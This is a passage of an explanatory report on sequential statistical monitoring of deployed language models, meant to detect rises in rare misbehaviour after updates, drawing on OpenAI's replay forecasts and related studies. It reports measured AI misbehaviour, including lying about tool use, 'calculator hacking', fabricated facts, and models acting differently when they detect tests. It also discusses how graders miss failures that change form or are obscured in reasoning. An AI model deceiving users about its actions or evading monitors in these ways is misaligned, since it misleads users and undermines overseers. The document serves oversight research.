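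Zhou and colleagues tested the method on three sets of data. In restaurant reviews, the share that mentioned ambiance rose from 52% to 88%. In bird photographs, the share with a yellow bill rose from 17% to 64% in one test, and the share with a white crown rose from 30% to 95% in another. The third set came from an AI system that drafts clinical notes at the University of California, San Francisco, and covered the 60 days before and after a model update in February 2026. The vendor had disclosed little about the update except its date.

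On the reviews, the white-crowned birds and the clinical notes, the monitors that learned what to look for detected the change sooner than those with a fixed measure. On the reviews, the monitor that used questions was the fastest apart from one that was given the true direction of the change, and it was only slightly slower than that one. Embeddings worked better than the questions on the clinical notes, probably because the update had changed the whole structure of the drafts. The questions were still useful to the hospital's staff. In one run, the share of notes from which doctors removed unnecessary content fell from 91% to 68%, which matched the doctors' impressions of the update.

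The calibration set replaces exact knowledge of the old distribution, so the false-alarm guarantee holds only in the limit as the set grows. In simulations without a change, sets of 30 observations were enough to keep the average run length at or above its target. With sets of 10, the average fell short of the longest target, 10,000 observations.

These results don't apply to rare failures. When the failure rate is 10 per 100,000 turns, a calibration set of 30 turns has a 99.7% chance of containing no failures. A gambler betting on such failures would then start from an average of zero, so clean turns would leave its wealth unchanged and each failure would multiply it by 1.5, at the stakes Zhou and colleagues used. A detector meant to give one false alarm a year would give one within about four days. The company would again need about 500,000 turns to know the behavior's normal rate to within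 14%.

The method is also expensive if a language model proposes the questions. Runs on the clinical notes, each monitoring at most 250 notes, had a median cost of $13.59, or at least five cents a note. Even at that price, monitoring 50,000 turns a day would cost about $2,700 a day, and the language model has to go through the earlier turns again for every new question. A company could instead run the method on a small sample to look for broad changes that nobody anticipated, then write a grader for whatever it finds and count that behavior with an ordinary chart.

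## What do grading errors do to an alarm?

The calculations so far have treated the grader's labels as correct. Real graders miss some failures and flag some clean turns by mistake. When failures are rare, the mistaken flags can outnumber the correct ones. A chart of the flags may then take three weeks to detect a doubling of the failure rate, compared with 2.8 days with perfect labels.

### Eight more flags per 100,000 turns

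Two numbers describe a grader's errors. Its sensitivity, s, is the share of real failures that it flags. Its false-positive rate, f, is the share of clean turns that it flags by mistake. If a share p of all turns are failures, the grader flags this share of turns:

q = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose s is 80% and f is 0.1%. Such a grader is right about 999 of every 1,000 clean turns, but at the old rate there are 9,999 clean turns for every failure. The flags per 100,000 turns are:

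at the old rate: 0.8 × 10 + 0.001 × 99,990 ≈ 108

at the doubled rate: 0.8 × 20 + 0.001 × 99,980 ≈ 116

Doubling the failure rate therefore raises the number of flags by only 7.4%. At 50,000 graded turns a day, the grader flags about 54 turns before the change, including 4 real failures, and about 58 after it, including 8 real failures. The daily count of flags has a standard deviation of about 7, so the four extra flags are hard to notice.

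The information per turn has the same formula as before, with the flag rates in place of the failure rates:

q1 × ln(q1/q0) + (1 − q1) × ln((1 − q1)/(1 − q0)) = 0.00000289

With perfect labels, the evidence per turn was 0.0000386, about 13 times as much as with the flags. A CUSUM on the flags, set to give one false alarm a year, takes about 1.06 million turns, or 21 days, to detect the doubling. The delay grows less than 13-fold because evidence that builds up slowly also causes fewer false alarms, so the threshold can be lower.

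False positives do most of the damage. The table keeps the sensitivity at 80%:

| False-positive rate | Flags per 100,000 turns, before and after a doubling | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 and 16 | 3.3 days |
| 0.001% | 9 and 17 | 3.6 days |
| 0.01% | 18 and 26 | 5.8 days |
| 0.1% | 108 and 116 | 21 days |
| 1% | 1,008 and 1,016 | 83 days |

If the grader misses a fifth of the failures, the alarm goes off only half a day later. To keep the delay under a week, the false-positive rate has to be about as low as the failure rate, which is 0.01% here.

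Some graders appear to produce very few false positives. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured misbehavior in ChatGPT conversations with graders based on OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking model. They caution that their rates come from fixed grading procedures that are "validated but may be imperfect". One grader looked for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. In a simulated deployment of GPT-5.4, it flagged about 1.7 turns per 100,000. Even if every one of those flags was a mistake, the false-positive rate in that sample was only about 0.0017%. However, this figure covers a single behavior, and the graders ran at high reasoning effort, which is expensive.

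### When the update changes the grader's mistakes

If the grader's error rates stay constant, they only delay the chart's alarm. But an update can change them. Suppose the new version writes in a warmer style, and a grader for sycophancy now wrongly flags 0.11% of clean turns instead of 0.10%, or one more in every 10,000. The flag rate rises from 108 to 118 per 100,000 turns, a larger increase than if sycophancy had actually doubled. The chart raises an alarm after about 16 days, although the model misbehaves no more than before.

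Converting the flags back into an estimated failure rate doesn't help. Solving the formula for p gives:

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

If the company uses the new flag rate with the old value of f, it gets 22.5 failures per 100,000 turns and wrongly concludes that misbehavior has more than doubled. Grading more turns would only make it reach this conclusion sooner.

The opposite fault, a drop in the grader's sensitivity (the share of failures it recognizes), can hide a real rise. If failures double but sensitivity falls from 80% to 40% because they take a different form, the grader catches 8 failures per 100,000 turns both before and after. The flag rate stays the same, even if the grader has no false positives. If sensitivity falls only to 60%, the chart takes about eight weeks to detect the doubling. Sensitivity could fall because detecting deceptive behavior often relies on the model's written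 reasoning, and Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to obscure their intent.

The company may also update the grader, which can change the scores. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of language models that score essays, compared five pairs of successive model versions. In the largest shift, the newer version scored essays more harshly by two-thirds of a rubric step on each of five criteria, while two other updates made scoring more lenient. A company should keep its grader's version and prompt fixed during a comparison, or regrade both periods with the new grader.

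For graders that another company can change without notice, *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes anchors, which are items with human labels that the current grader rescores at regular intervals. The items and labels never change, so only a change in the grader can alter the gap between its scores and the labels. If the anchors raise an alarm before the main monitor does, or within a set window after it, the method attributes the alarm to a change in the grader. It did so in all 60 runs with a real version change. A common alternative, a significance test on a rolling window, raised false alarms in 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed.

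Anchors can't show whether an unchanged grader is grading a new model's replies incorrectly, because they contain none of those replies. To check this, the company needs human labels on the new version's replies.

### Checking the flagged turns

There are 54 flags a day, few enough for the company to check each one with a second grader. In this example, the second grader confirms 90% of the real failures it receives and 5% of the mistaken flags. The table compares three charts, each with one false alarm a year under normal conditions.

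| What the chart counts | Average delay after a doubling | If the update raises f to 0.11% | If the update halves s |
|---|---|---|---|
| All flags | 21 days | False alarm after about 16 days | A doubling stays hidden |
| Flags that a second grader confirms | 5.2 days | Depends on the second grader | A doubling stays hidden |
| Flags that a person confirms | 3.3 days plus the wait for labels | A few more flags to read | A doubling stays hidden |

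The second grader takes little compute because it reads so few turns. It protects less well against a change of style if it makes the same mistakes as the first grader. If it still rejects 95% of the mistaken flags that the new style causes, false alarms come about every 200 days instead of once a year. If it confirms all of them, the chart raises a false alarm in about three days, much sooner than a chart of all flags would. Two prompts for the same model may well lead to the same mistakes, so the second grader should be a different model, and the company should test it on replies from the new version.

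Charting only the cases that a person has confirmed almost eliminates the problem of false positives. Even if reviewers wrongly confirm one mistaken flag in 100, the delay is only 3.6 days. Waiting for labels adds to the delay. If reviewers take two days, the alarm comes about 5.3 days after the doubling, and if they take a week, it comes after about 10. Both are shorter than 21 days, but at 10 million turns a day, each day of waiting exposes users to another 1,000 failures caused by the update.

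Reviewers also have to work through the flags from oldest to newest. If they confirm the obvious cases first, failures reach the chart before the clean turns that should offset them, and the chart rises too fast. The company can avoid this by advancing the chart only as far as the oldest unreviewed flag. It should also mix flagged turns from both versions without telling reviewers which version each came from, since people who expect a new release to be worse may judge it more harshly.

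A faster chart, based on the second grader's flags, can run alongside the chart of confirmed cases. If it raises an alarm, reviewers could check the flagged turns first, but the decision to roll back would still depend on confirmed cases.

### Looking for failures the grader misses

Checking flags can't recover a failure that the first grader never flagged. People could look for these failures by reading a random sample of unflagged turns from both versions, but this takes far too long when the behavior is rare. Suppose an update doubles the failure rate and halves the grader's sensitivity, so that the grader misses 12 failures per 100,000 turns instead of 2. A team that reads 500 random turns a day would find one of these missed failures about every 17 days.

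Reading turns that are more likely to be failures works much better. Suppose a loose filter, such as one based on user complaints, selects 1% of the unflagged turns and captures half of the missed failures. The team still reads about 500 turns a day, but it finds three missed failures a day after the update, compared with one every two days before it. A CUSUM on these cases would detect the rise in about two days, plus the wait for labels. The filter has to be able to select the kinds of failure the grader misses. Li found that a rule for calling in an expensive grader works badly when it depends on the scores of a cheap one that can't detect the fault. One such rule caught the problem only by using the expensive grader so often that it cost 87% to 89% as much as grading everything with that grader. Another rule, which used the expensive grader more often as evidence of a decline grew, cost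 21% to 28% as much.

It can also be a mistake to leave out the turns that the grader is sure about. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, consider a company that has both versions' answers to the same prompts and must decide whether accuracy has improved, worsened or hardly changed. An automatic judge assesses every answer, and people label some of them. The usual method, Neyman allocation, seldom selects prompts on which the judge is confident. Each label counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, so a single label that contradicted the judge on one of those prompts would outweigh many others. A sequential test has to allow for such a label even if none appears, so it takes longer to reach a decision. With a judge that was right 99.9% of the time, this method took more labels than with one that was right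 93.3% of the time. Zhou, Xie and Liu's design instead selects each prompt for labelling with a probability at least proportional to how far its outcome could fall below the judge's prediction. They tested it on question answering, where errors are much more common than in the running example, but a company that wants to clear an update faces the same difficulty with turns that its grader confidently passes.

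Another remedy is to estimate s and f again after each update. Xie recommends that companies be ready to suspend old calibration guarantees after a change and rebuild them. Re-estimating the false-positive rate is too slow to be much use, however. In ten days the company grades 500,000 turns and finds about 500 mistaken flags, give or take 22. That is an uncertainty of 4.5 flags per 100,000 turns, more than half the effect of a doubling. People also have to read every flag to get this estimate, so the company may as well chart the cases they confirm.

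Sensitivity is easier to check, because only a large drop in it can hide a doubling of the failure rate. With 20 known failures from the new version, a grader with 80% sensitivity would catch 16 on average, and one with 40% would catch 8. The company has to find these failures without using the grader, for example in user reports or by giving the new version conversations in which earlier versions misbehaved.

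### Detecting harm with few labels, or none

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) addresses a similar problem, in which a deployed model stays the same while its input data change. Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that many such changes are harmless and that an alarm should go off only if the model's error rate has risen by more than a chosen tolerance. They use labeled data to compute an upper bound on the old error rate. As new labels arrive, they update a lower bound on the current error rate that remains valid however often anyone checks it. The alarm goes off when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

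This limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm. It requires independent observations, a bounded measure of error, and true labels, though the labels may arrive late or in batches. In a test with distorted images of handwritten digits, only moving the digit within the image consistently raised the error rate enough to trigger an alarm, although this distortion looked the mildest to a person.

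A model update doesn't break these assumptions, because the method counts the true errors of whichever model is running. But the method needs many labels. In one of their simulations, 1,000 labels gave an upper bound about 2.5 percentage points above the estimated error rate, a margin 250 times the failure rate in the running example.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs fewer true labels because it also uses automatic ones. The method averages the automatic labels over many cases, then corrects that average by the mean difference between true and automatic labels in a small sample. The corrected estimate is unbiased however poor the automatic labels are, and it stays unbiased after an update if the true labels are a random sample from the current version.

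Adding automatic labels made the alarm only modestly faster. In a test with a language model that answered questions, the error rate passed the limit at step 280. With one true label and 15 automatic ones at each step, the method raised its alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for true labels alone. For rare failures, the gain depends on the grader's false-positive rate. If failures occur at the old rate and the grader catches 80% of them, a false-positive rate of 0.1% would let automatic labels replace at most about 6% of the human labels in a random sample. A rate of 0.001% would let them replace up to about 70%.

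Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, train a second model to predict where the deployed model makes large errors, so they need no true labels after deployment. They choose a cutoff that separates large predicted errors from small ones reasonably well, then track the share of deployment cases above it. On artificial changes to four datasets, the method detected 83% of the harmful changes, and 11% of its alarms were false. On US census data from different states and years, it detected 48%, and about 2% of its alarms were false.

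The guarantee against false alarms assumes that f, the share of cases wrongly placed above the cutoff, doesn't rise after deployment. Amoukou and colleagues report that this held in about half of their tests, and that the excess in the other half was "often less than 0.01". That is small for the common errors they studied, but in the running example an excess of 0.01 would add 1,000 mistaken flags per 100,000 turns, while a doubling of misbehavior would add only 8 flags. A model update makes the assumption even less safe, because the second model learned to predict the old version's mistakes.

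Other methods have the same weakness. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) presents a method that detects a change in how common each class is, provided that the cases within each class look the same as before. For a grader, this means s and f stay fixed. The assumption is plausible when a disease becomes more common but its symptoms don't change, but much less plausible after a model update, because a different model writes both the failures and the clean replies.

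*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) turns the scores of any automatic checker into alarms with a limited false-alarm rate. A few hundred labeled examples were enough to set this up. The method monitors single tasks that an AI agent carries out in several steps, and its false-alarm guarantee applies to tasks like those in the labeled set. If an update changes the scores that successful tasks receive, the company has to label a new set before it can rely on the guarantee again.

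## How can a change in the model be told from a change in its users?

The misbehavior rate depends on what people ask as well as on how the model answers, so a rise doesn't prove that the model has become worse, even with perfect labels. If a news event brings more of the conversations in which the model tends to fail, failures per 100,000 turns go up without any change to the model. To attribute the rise to an update, the company has to compare the old and new versions on the same kind of traffic.

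### How much the rate moves between updates

The best public evidence on this comes from OpenAI, where Williams and colleagues graded about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations for 20 unwanted behaviors. The conversations ran from August 2025 to March 2026 and covered four successive deployments in the GPT-5 series. The researchers also tracked each behavior's weekly rate within three of the deployments, leaving out GPT-5.4 because its data covered only two weeks. The median variation within a deployment was larger than the median change between one deployment and the next. Above the 75th percentile, the changes between deployments were larger, so the largest changes tended to come with new models.

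Users may not account for all of the variation within a deployment. Williams and colleagues caution that OpenAI updated system prompts and made other adjustments while the models were in service. Chance must also have contributed, because the GPT-5.2 sample had roughly 27,000 conversations a week, and a behavior with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would appear in about three of them.

A fairly small drift is enough to upset a CUSUM chart. The table shows how a chart set for a baseline of 10 failures per 100,000 turns and one false alarm a year behaves if a change in users moves the rate and the model stays the same:

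| Failures per 100,000 turns | Average time to an alarm |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1 year |
| 11 | 4 months |
| 12 | 7 weeks |
| 15 | 9 days |

When these alarms go off, the failure rate has risen, but the update didn't cause the rise. The company could avoid most of them by setting the baseline at 15 failures per 100,000, the top of the range. But a chart tuned to detect a doubling from 15 tends to rise only when the rate is above 21.6, so it would be very slow to catch an update that raised the rate from 10 to 20.

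### Several failures from one user

The charts also rely on turns being independent, and turns from the same user often aren't. Suppose failures appear in the sample in pairs, because a user who gets one bad reply soon gets another. The average failure rate is still 10 per 100,000, but each pair raises the chart by 1.39 at once. False alarms then occur about once a month instead of once a year. Raising the threshold from 6.1 to about 10.8 brings false alarms back to once a year, but increases the average delay in detecting a doubling of the failure rate from 2.8 to 4.8 days.

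Grading only a small share of turns removes much of this problem. A company that serves 10 million turns a day and grades 50,000 of them is grading one in 200. Even if an affected user receives 20 bad replies, a sample that contains one of them has only about a 10% chance of containing another. Such repeats are more likely when the company grades a large share of a small group's traffic. Light sampling also doesn't help when one event affects thousands of users on the same day.

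*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) shows how much the choice of unit of analysis can matter. The audit sent the same prompts, with 36 different founder names, to a model on OpenAI's servers about a year apart, and looked for changes in nine comparisons between groups. When the analysis treated names, rather than individual model calls, as the independent units, none of the nine changes was significant after correction for multiple tests. A joint test of all nine still indicated a change (p = 0.005).

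### A group that keeps the old version

In a staged rollout, the company can assign users at random to the new version or to a holdback group that stays on the old one. Both groups live through the same holidays and news events, so a difference between them that is too large to be due to chance must come from the update.

A simple sequential test for rare failures looks only at which version each failure came from. If the company grades equal numbers of turns from both versions and their rates are the same, each failure is equally likely to come from either. If the new version fails twice as often, a failure comes from it with probability 2/3. The SPRT scores are therefore:

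failure from the new version: ln((2/3)/(1/2)) = +0.288

failure from the old version: ln((1/3)/(1/2)) = −0.405

The test doesn't count clean turns, and the company doesn't need to know the baseline rate. If a news event doubles the failures in both groups, the only effect is that the test reaches a decision sooner. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (Lindon and Malek, 2020) presents a more general test of this kind that doesn't require the company to specify the size of the difference in advance. In the paper's simulated example, the error rates of two software versions rise and fluctuate together while the ratio between them stays fixed.

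This protection makes detection slower. With 25,000 graded turns a day from each version, the grader finds 2.5 failures a day from the old version and, if the rate has doubled, 5 from the new one. For error probabilities of 1% and 10%, the test takes about nine days on average to confirm the doubling, compared with two days for an SPRT that treats the old rate as known.

The slower test can still spare users many failures. Suppose the new version serves only 1% of 10 million turns a day, which is enough to supply 25,000 turns for grading. A doubling of the failure rate then causes 10 extra failures a day, or about 90 before the test confirms the increase. If the company instead released the update to everyone and used an ordinary CUSUM chart, users would receive about 2,750 extra failures in the 2.8 days before the chart detected the increase.

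However, grading a quarter of a small group's traffic brings back the problem of repeated users. If failures come in pairs from the same user, both count for the same version, and the chance of a false alarm rises from 1% to about 7%. Spotify's *Bringing Sequential Testing to Experiments with Longitudinal Data (Part 1)* (2023) calls this general problem the "peeking problem 2.0". In Part 2, Spotify reports that standard sequential tests can produce too many false positives when a user contributes several measurements. Counting at most one failure per user is a crude but effective fix here.

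### Netflix's canary tests

Software companies already run such comparisons under the name of canary tests. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, describe the method at Netflix. A small random group of users receives the new version of the application, and a control group receives the existing one. The test estimates the whole distribution of a measurement in each group, such as the delay before a film starts, because a bug can make long delays more common without changing the average. Around each estimate it draws a band of half-width:

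0.85 × √((ln ln(en) + 0.8 ln(1612/α)) / n)

Here n is the number of observations in the group and α is the chance that the true distribution ever leaves the band. The test raises an alarm when the two bands separate at any point. Because the guarantee covers every n at once, engineers can check the results as often as they like. The test can also end without an alarm once the bands are narrow enough to rule out any difference larger than the developer's chosen tolerance.

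In one case, the test detected an increase in starting delays after about 65 seconds. In another, a bug prevented playback on some devices, and the test detected the drop in successful starts after 11 seconds. Lindon and colleagues estimate that Netflix's earlier tests, designed for a single look at the data, would have taken at least 30 minutes. These are two selected successes, so they show how fast the method can be but not how often it misses a bug.

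For counts of events, the method compares the time gaps between events. That works when events arrive many times a second, but it is far too slow for rare misbehavior. If one version fails twice as often as the other, the distributions of their gaps differ by at most 0.25 at any point. At a 1% error level, the bands are narrow enough to separate only after about 400 failures from the old version and 800 from the new one. In the running example, that takes more than five months, compared with nine days for the test based on which version failed.

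Lindon and colleagues also point out that their comparison of gaps assumes a steady flow of events. This assumption is reasonable when a test lasts seconds but doubtful when it runs for long, although daily patterns affect both groups equally. They suggest using Lindon and Malek's test instead. *Anytime-Valid A/B Testing of Counting Processes* gives running bounds on the cumulative rate of events such as crashes in each group and on the difference between them, so an engineer can see how much worse a new version is.

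### Dilution

A comparison is much less able to detect a rise in failures if the company doesn't separate the versions properly. If an update doubles the failure rate but serves only 10% of traffic, the overall rate rises only from 10 to 11 per 100,000, so a chart of all traffic would take about four months to raise an alarm.

Dilution can also occur inside the experiment. Suppose a router sends half of the new group's requests to another model that fails at the old rate. The group's failure rate is then 15 per 100,000 instead of 20, and even a test designed for that smaller difference needs about a month. Counting only the turns that the new version wrote would undo the dilution. But the router may send harder questions to the new version, so those turns would no longer be a random sample, and the original problem could return.

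The company also can't use a holdback group to detect a change that affects both groups. If a fault in a shared safety classifier doubles the failure rate in both, the ratio between the two versions' rates stays the same. So the company still needs an ordinary chart, and a way to interpret its alarms once everyone has the new version.

### Adjusting for the mix of conversations

Hospitals can't assign patients to last year's surgeon, so they adjust for risk instead. An ordinary CUSUM may respond to a change in the mix of patients rather than in the quality of surgery, as *Risk adjusted EWMA control chart based on support vector machine* notes. A chart that Stefan Steiner and colleagues published in 2000 allows for this by combining risk-adjusted scores with the reset at zero. Steiner and Woodall give the general formulas, in which p is the patient's expected probability of death:

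death: ln(R / (1 − p + Rp))

survival: ln(1 / (1 − p + Rp))

R is the factor by which the odds of death rise in the change the chart is meant to catch, commonly 2 (a doubling). These scores are optimal by Moustakides's theorem when all patients have the same risk, and Steiner and Woodall think they are probably close to optimal when risks differ.

When failures are rare, the adjustment changes almost only the amount that each clean turn subtracts from the running total. Suppose the model fails in 40 of every 100,000 turns about medicine and in 5 of every 100,000 others. If a seventh of the turns are medical, the overall rate is 10 per 100,000. A failure adds 0.693 to the total in either group, while a clean turn subtracts 0.0004 if it is medical and 0.00005 if it isn't.

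Suppose a flu epidemic doubles the share of medical turns. The overall rate rises to 15 with no change in the model, and an ordinary chart raises an alarm after about nine days. The adjusted chart subtracts enough for the extra medical turns to offset the extra failures. It gives a false alarm about every eight months instead of once a year, but only because failures of all kinds now arrive faster.

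The expected failure rates have to come from the old version's record. Gomon and colleagues estimate each patient's risk by logistic regression, and a company could estimate each turn's risk the same way from its topic, language and product. But a baseline sample of 500,000 turns contains only about 50 failures. If these are split among ten topics, a typical topic has about five, and the standard error of its estimated failure rate is about 45% of the rate itself. The adjustment can therefore use only a few broad categories, and it misses any change in users within them.

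The company should also adjust only for things that were fixed before the model could influence the conversation, such as the topic of the user's first message. Surgical charts follow the same rule. According to *Risk-adjusted monitoring of surgical performance*, they use characteristics that exist before the operation, such as age and blood pressure. The company shouldn't adjust for the length of the conversation, because a more flattering model may keep people talking for longer, and the adjustment would then hide part of the harm.

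### Replaying old conversations

Replay keeps the users' side of the comparison fixed. Williams and colleagues cut off a recent conversation after a randomly chosen user message. The new model then writes the next reply, and a grader labels it. By repeating this for many conversations, the company can estimate before release how often the new model would misbehave on the old model's traffic.

After a release, replaying old conversations can also show how much of a rise comes from the model and how much from its users. Suppose the failure rate doubled from 10 to 20 per 100,000, and the new version fails at a rate of 15 when it replays conversations from before the update. The change in the model would then account for a 1.5-fold increase (from 10 to 15), and the change in conversations for a further 1.33-fold increase (from 15 to 20). This holds only if replay reproduces real conditions. The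 company can check that by replaying the old version on its own conversations, which should give a rate of about 10.

Replay needs many replies because it compares two estimated rates. To detect a doubling of the rate with error probabilities of 1% and 10%, the company would have to grade about 390,000 replies from each version. But the conversations already exist, so the company can finish as fast as its computing capacity allows instead of waiting for new traffic.

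Another advantage of replayed prompts is that models rarely recognize them as tests. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real use or evaluation. It labeled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations, compared with 99% to 100% of conventional tests. A model that behaves better when it detects a test is therefore less likely to distort the results.

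Conversations that involve tools are harder to replay, since a web page or a file may have changed in the meantime. For coding agents, OpenAI had a second model simulate the tools' responses, with access to the original conversation, the code as it was then and a record of past tool calls. Another model was then used to tell real sessions from simulated ones. It mistook the simulation for the real session 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulator lacked these aids, the rate was 11.6%.

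### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

OpenAI tested replay by forecasting the rates of all 20 behaviors for GPT-5.4 and comparing them with about 700,000 real conversations from March 12 to 26, 2026. Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on March 6, before the release. They then improved their method and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the conversations had taken place but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results.

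Replay was good at predicting the direction of large changes, and better than OpenAI's challenging prompts, which were taken from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. The challenging prompts cover only disallowed content, such as hate or extremism. Over three successive releases, rates of such content changed by at least 1.5-fold in 13 cases. Replay predicted the direction of 12 (92%), and the challenging prompts predicted 7 (54%). Nine of the 13 changes came from earlier releases, which the researchers analyzed in retrospect. Replay predicted all four of the changes from GPT-5.4 correctly, and the challenging prompts predicted two.

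Overall, replay did no better than assuming that each rate would stay where it was under GPT-5.2. It came closer for 11 of the 20 behaviors, but its average score, based on how probable each forecast made the observed counts, was slightly worse (p = 0.66 for the hypothesis that replay was better). Replay had the smaller error for eight of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but for only three of the other nine. A company can't know before the release which rates will change that much, so the 92% overstates how far it can rely on a given forecast.

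Some of the individual results, per 100,000 turns:

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast by replay | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools is impressive because the rate had tripled. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model passes off calculations as searches. Replay predicted a steep fall, but the rate tripled.

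To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. Any gap between the replayed rate and the real rate has to come from the replay setup, because the model and the conversations are the same. This gap explained most of the largest errors. Without it, the worst remaining error, due to changes in the conversations, would have been about 2.5-fold. They suspect the main fault was a difference between the software that generated the replies and the production software, and say they have since corrected it.

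### An alarm against a forecast

Using the forecast as the new version's baseline would let monitoring begin on the day of release. For calculator hacking, a chart set to catch a doubling from 1.7 per 100,000, with one false alarm a year, needs a threshold of about 4.4. This chart would have raised an alarm on the first day, whether it started at zero or with the usual head start of half the threshold. With the head start, the alarm would have come at the fourth failure, after about 11,000 graded turns, and without it at the seventh, after about 20,000.

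In that case the alarm would have been useful, because the behavior had become more common. For harassment it would have been misleading. A chart set to the forecast of 36.5 would have raised an alarm after about a day and a half, but the rate was only 13% higher than under GPT-5.2, so the alarm would mainly have reflected an error in the forecast.

Ordinary forecast errors are large enough to cause this. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold across its forecasts, and its worst errors were roughly ten times as large. If the forecast is 10 and the true rate is 15, the chart raises an alarm after about nine days on average. OpenAI also doesn't expect replay to measure behaviors that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

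It is safer to compare the replayed rates of both models. When GPT-5.2 went through the same procedure, its replayed harassment rate was 37.6, also far below the real rate of 56.0. Both models' replayed rates were too low by a similar factor, so comparing them correctly indicated little change. A company should therefore take its chart's baseline from real traffic, and compare replays of both versions to judge whether the model caused a rise.

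### Betting on the same prompts

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, turned this kind of comparison into a sequential test. Both versions answer the same prompts, and a scoring function gives each answer a number between 0 and 1, for example for toxicity. A small neural network φ learns from the earlier prompts how the two versions' scores differ. It then bets on the next prompt, and the result multiplies the gambler's wealth by:

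(1 + φ(old version's score) − φ(new version's score)) / e^ε

For a 5% false-alarm probability, the test declares a change when the wealth, which starts at 1, reaches 20. When ε is zero, the bet is fair if the versions behave alike, so the wealth is an e-process.

The tolerance ε lets the auditor ignore changes too small to matter. The test measures the distance between the versions as the largest average difference φ(old) − φ(new) that any permitted network could produce. If this distance is at most ε, the numerator averages at most 1 + ε, which is at most e^ε. Dividing by e^ε therefore keeps the bet unprofitable on average unless the distance exceeds ε.

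Richter and colleagues removed the safety training of three open models by training them on unsafe answers, saving ten versions of each along the way. With up to 2,000 prompts per test, they distinguished even the closest Llama 3 versions from the original almost 80% of the time. When they compared a model with itself, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5%.

They then trained Llama 3 on five sets of ordinary tasks and set ε to 0.0038, the distance produced by changing only the sampling settings. The test detected all five versions in every run. One of them, trained on describing code, detecting stereotypes and altering sentences, became more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less. An update can therefore increase a behavior unrelated to its purpose, so it is worth testing for more than the intended effect.

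Rare failures take far more prompts to detect. Toxicity scores vary from answer to answer, so every prompt provides some information. When answers are graded 0 or 1 and the failure rate rises from 10 to 20 per 100,000, nearly all prompts get two clean replies and leave the wealth unchanged. If the versions fail on different prompts, the best bet multiplies the wealth by 4/3 when only the new version fails and by 2/3 when only the old one does. The wealth then takes about 176,000 prompts to reach 20, even if the gambler knows the best bet from the start.

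Using the same prompts helps most when both versions fail on the same ones. If the new version failed on every prompt the old one did, plus an equal number of others, the shared failures would cancel out and about 43,000 prompts would be enough. The tolerance, ε, has to be tiny in either case. A doubling from 10 to 20 failures per 100,000 moves the distance by less than 0.0001, so a test with ε at 0.0038 would not flag it. Richter and colleagues acknowledge that their method isn't designed for highly isolated changes, such as a backdoor that only a particular prompt triggers.

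Several later projects depend less on the auditor knowing what to score. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* cites this test and presents the betting method, which learns from the text itself what has changed. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) turns a wider range of questions about model behavior into formal tests. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) compares a model before and after a modification, describes the differences in words, and tests whether each one is real. The method consistently recovered behaviors that the researchers had planted and also found unexpected side effects of real modifications. A company could run this kind of search on replayed conversations before a release and write a grader for each side effect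 that the test confirms.

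## What can people outside the company detect?

Researchers, customers and regulators don't see a company's traffic, so they can't count the failures in it. They can only send the same prompts repeatedly and compare the replies. This can be a cheap way to show that a model has changed, sometimes costing less than a dollar a year. Showing that the model misbehaves more often is much harder, especially if the misbehavior is rare.

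### Prompts on the border between two replies

Outsiders usually test a model through an API, the interface programs use to send it prompts. Most small changes to a model don't alter its reply to a simple prompt. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) therefore searches for the few prompts where even a tiny change to the model visibly affects the reply.

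A language model gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Near temperature zero, the model almost always picks the token with the highest score, so the first token of its response to a given prompt is usually the same. But on some prompts, which Chauvin and colleagues call border inputs, two tokens are nearly tied, and the first token varies between requests. If the weights change slightly, the tie breaks and one of the two tokens stops appearing.

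When only two tokens are in contention, their measure of how detectable a small change is reduces to:

p(1 − p) × (d/T)²

Here p is the probability of one of the two tokens, T is the temperature, and d is how strongly the change moves the gap between their scores. As T approaches zero, (d/T)² grows without limit. If the tokens are tied, p stays at 1/2, so the expression grows too. If one token leads, p(1 − p) shrinks much faster than T², so the change becomes undetectable.

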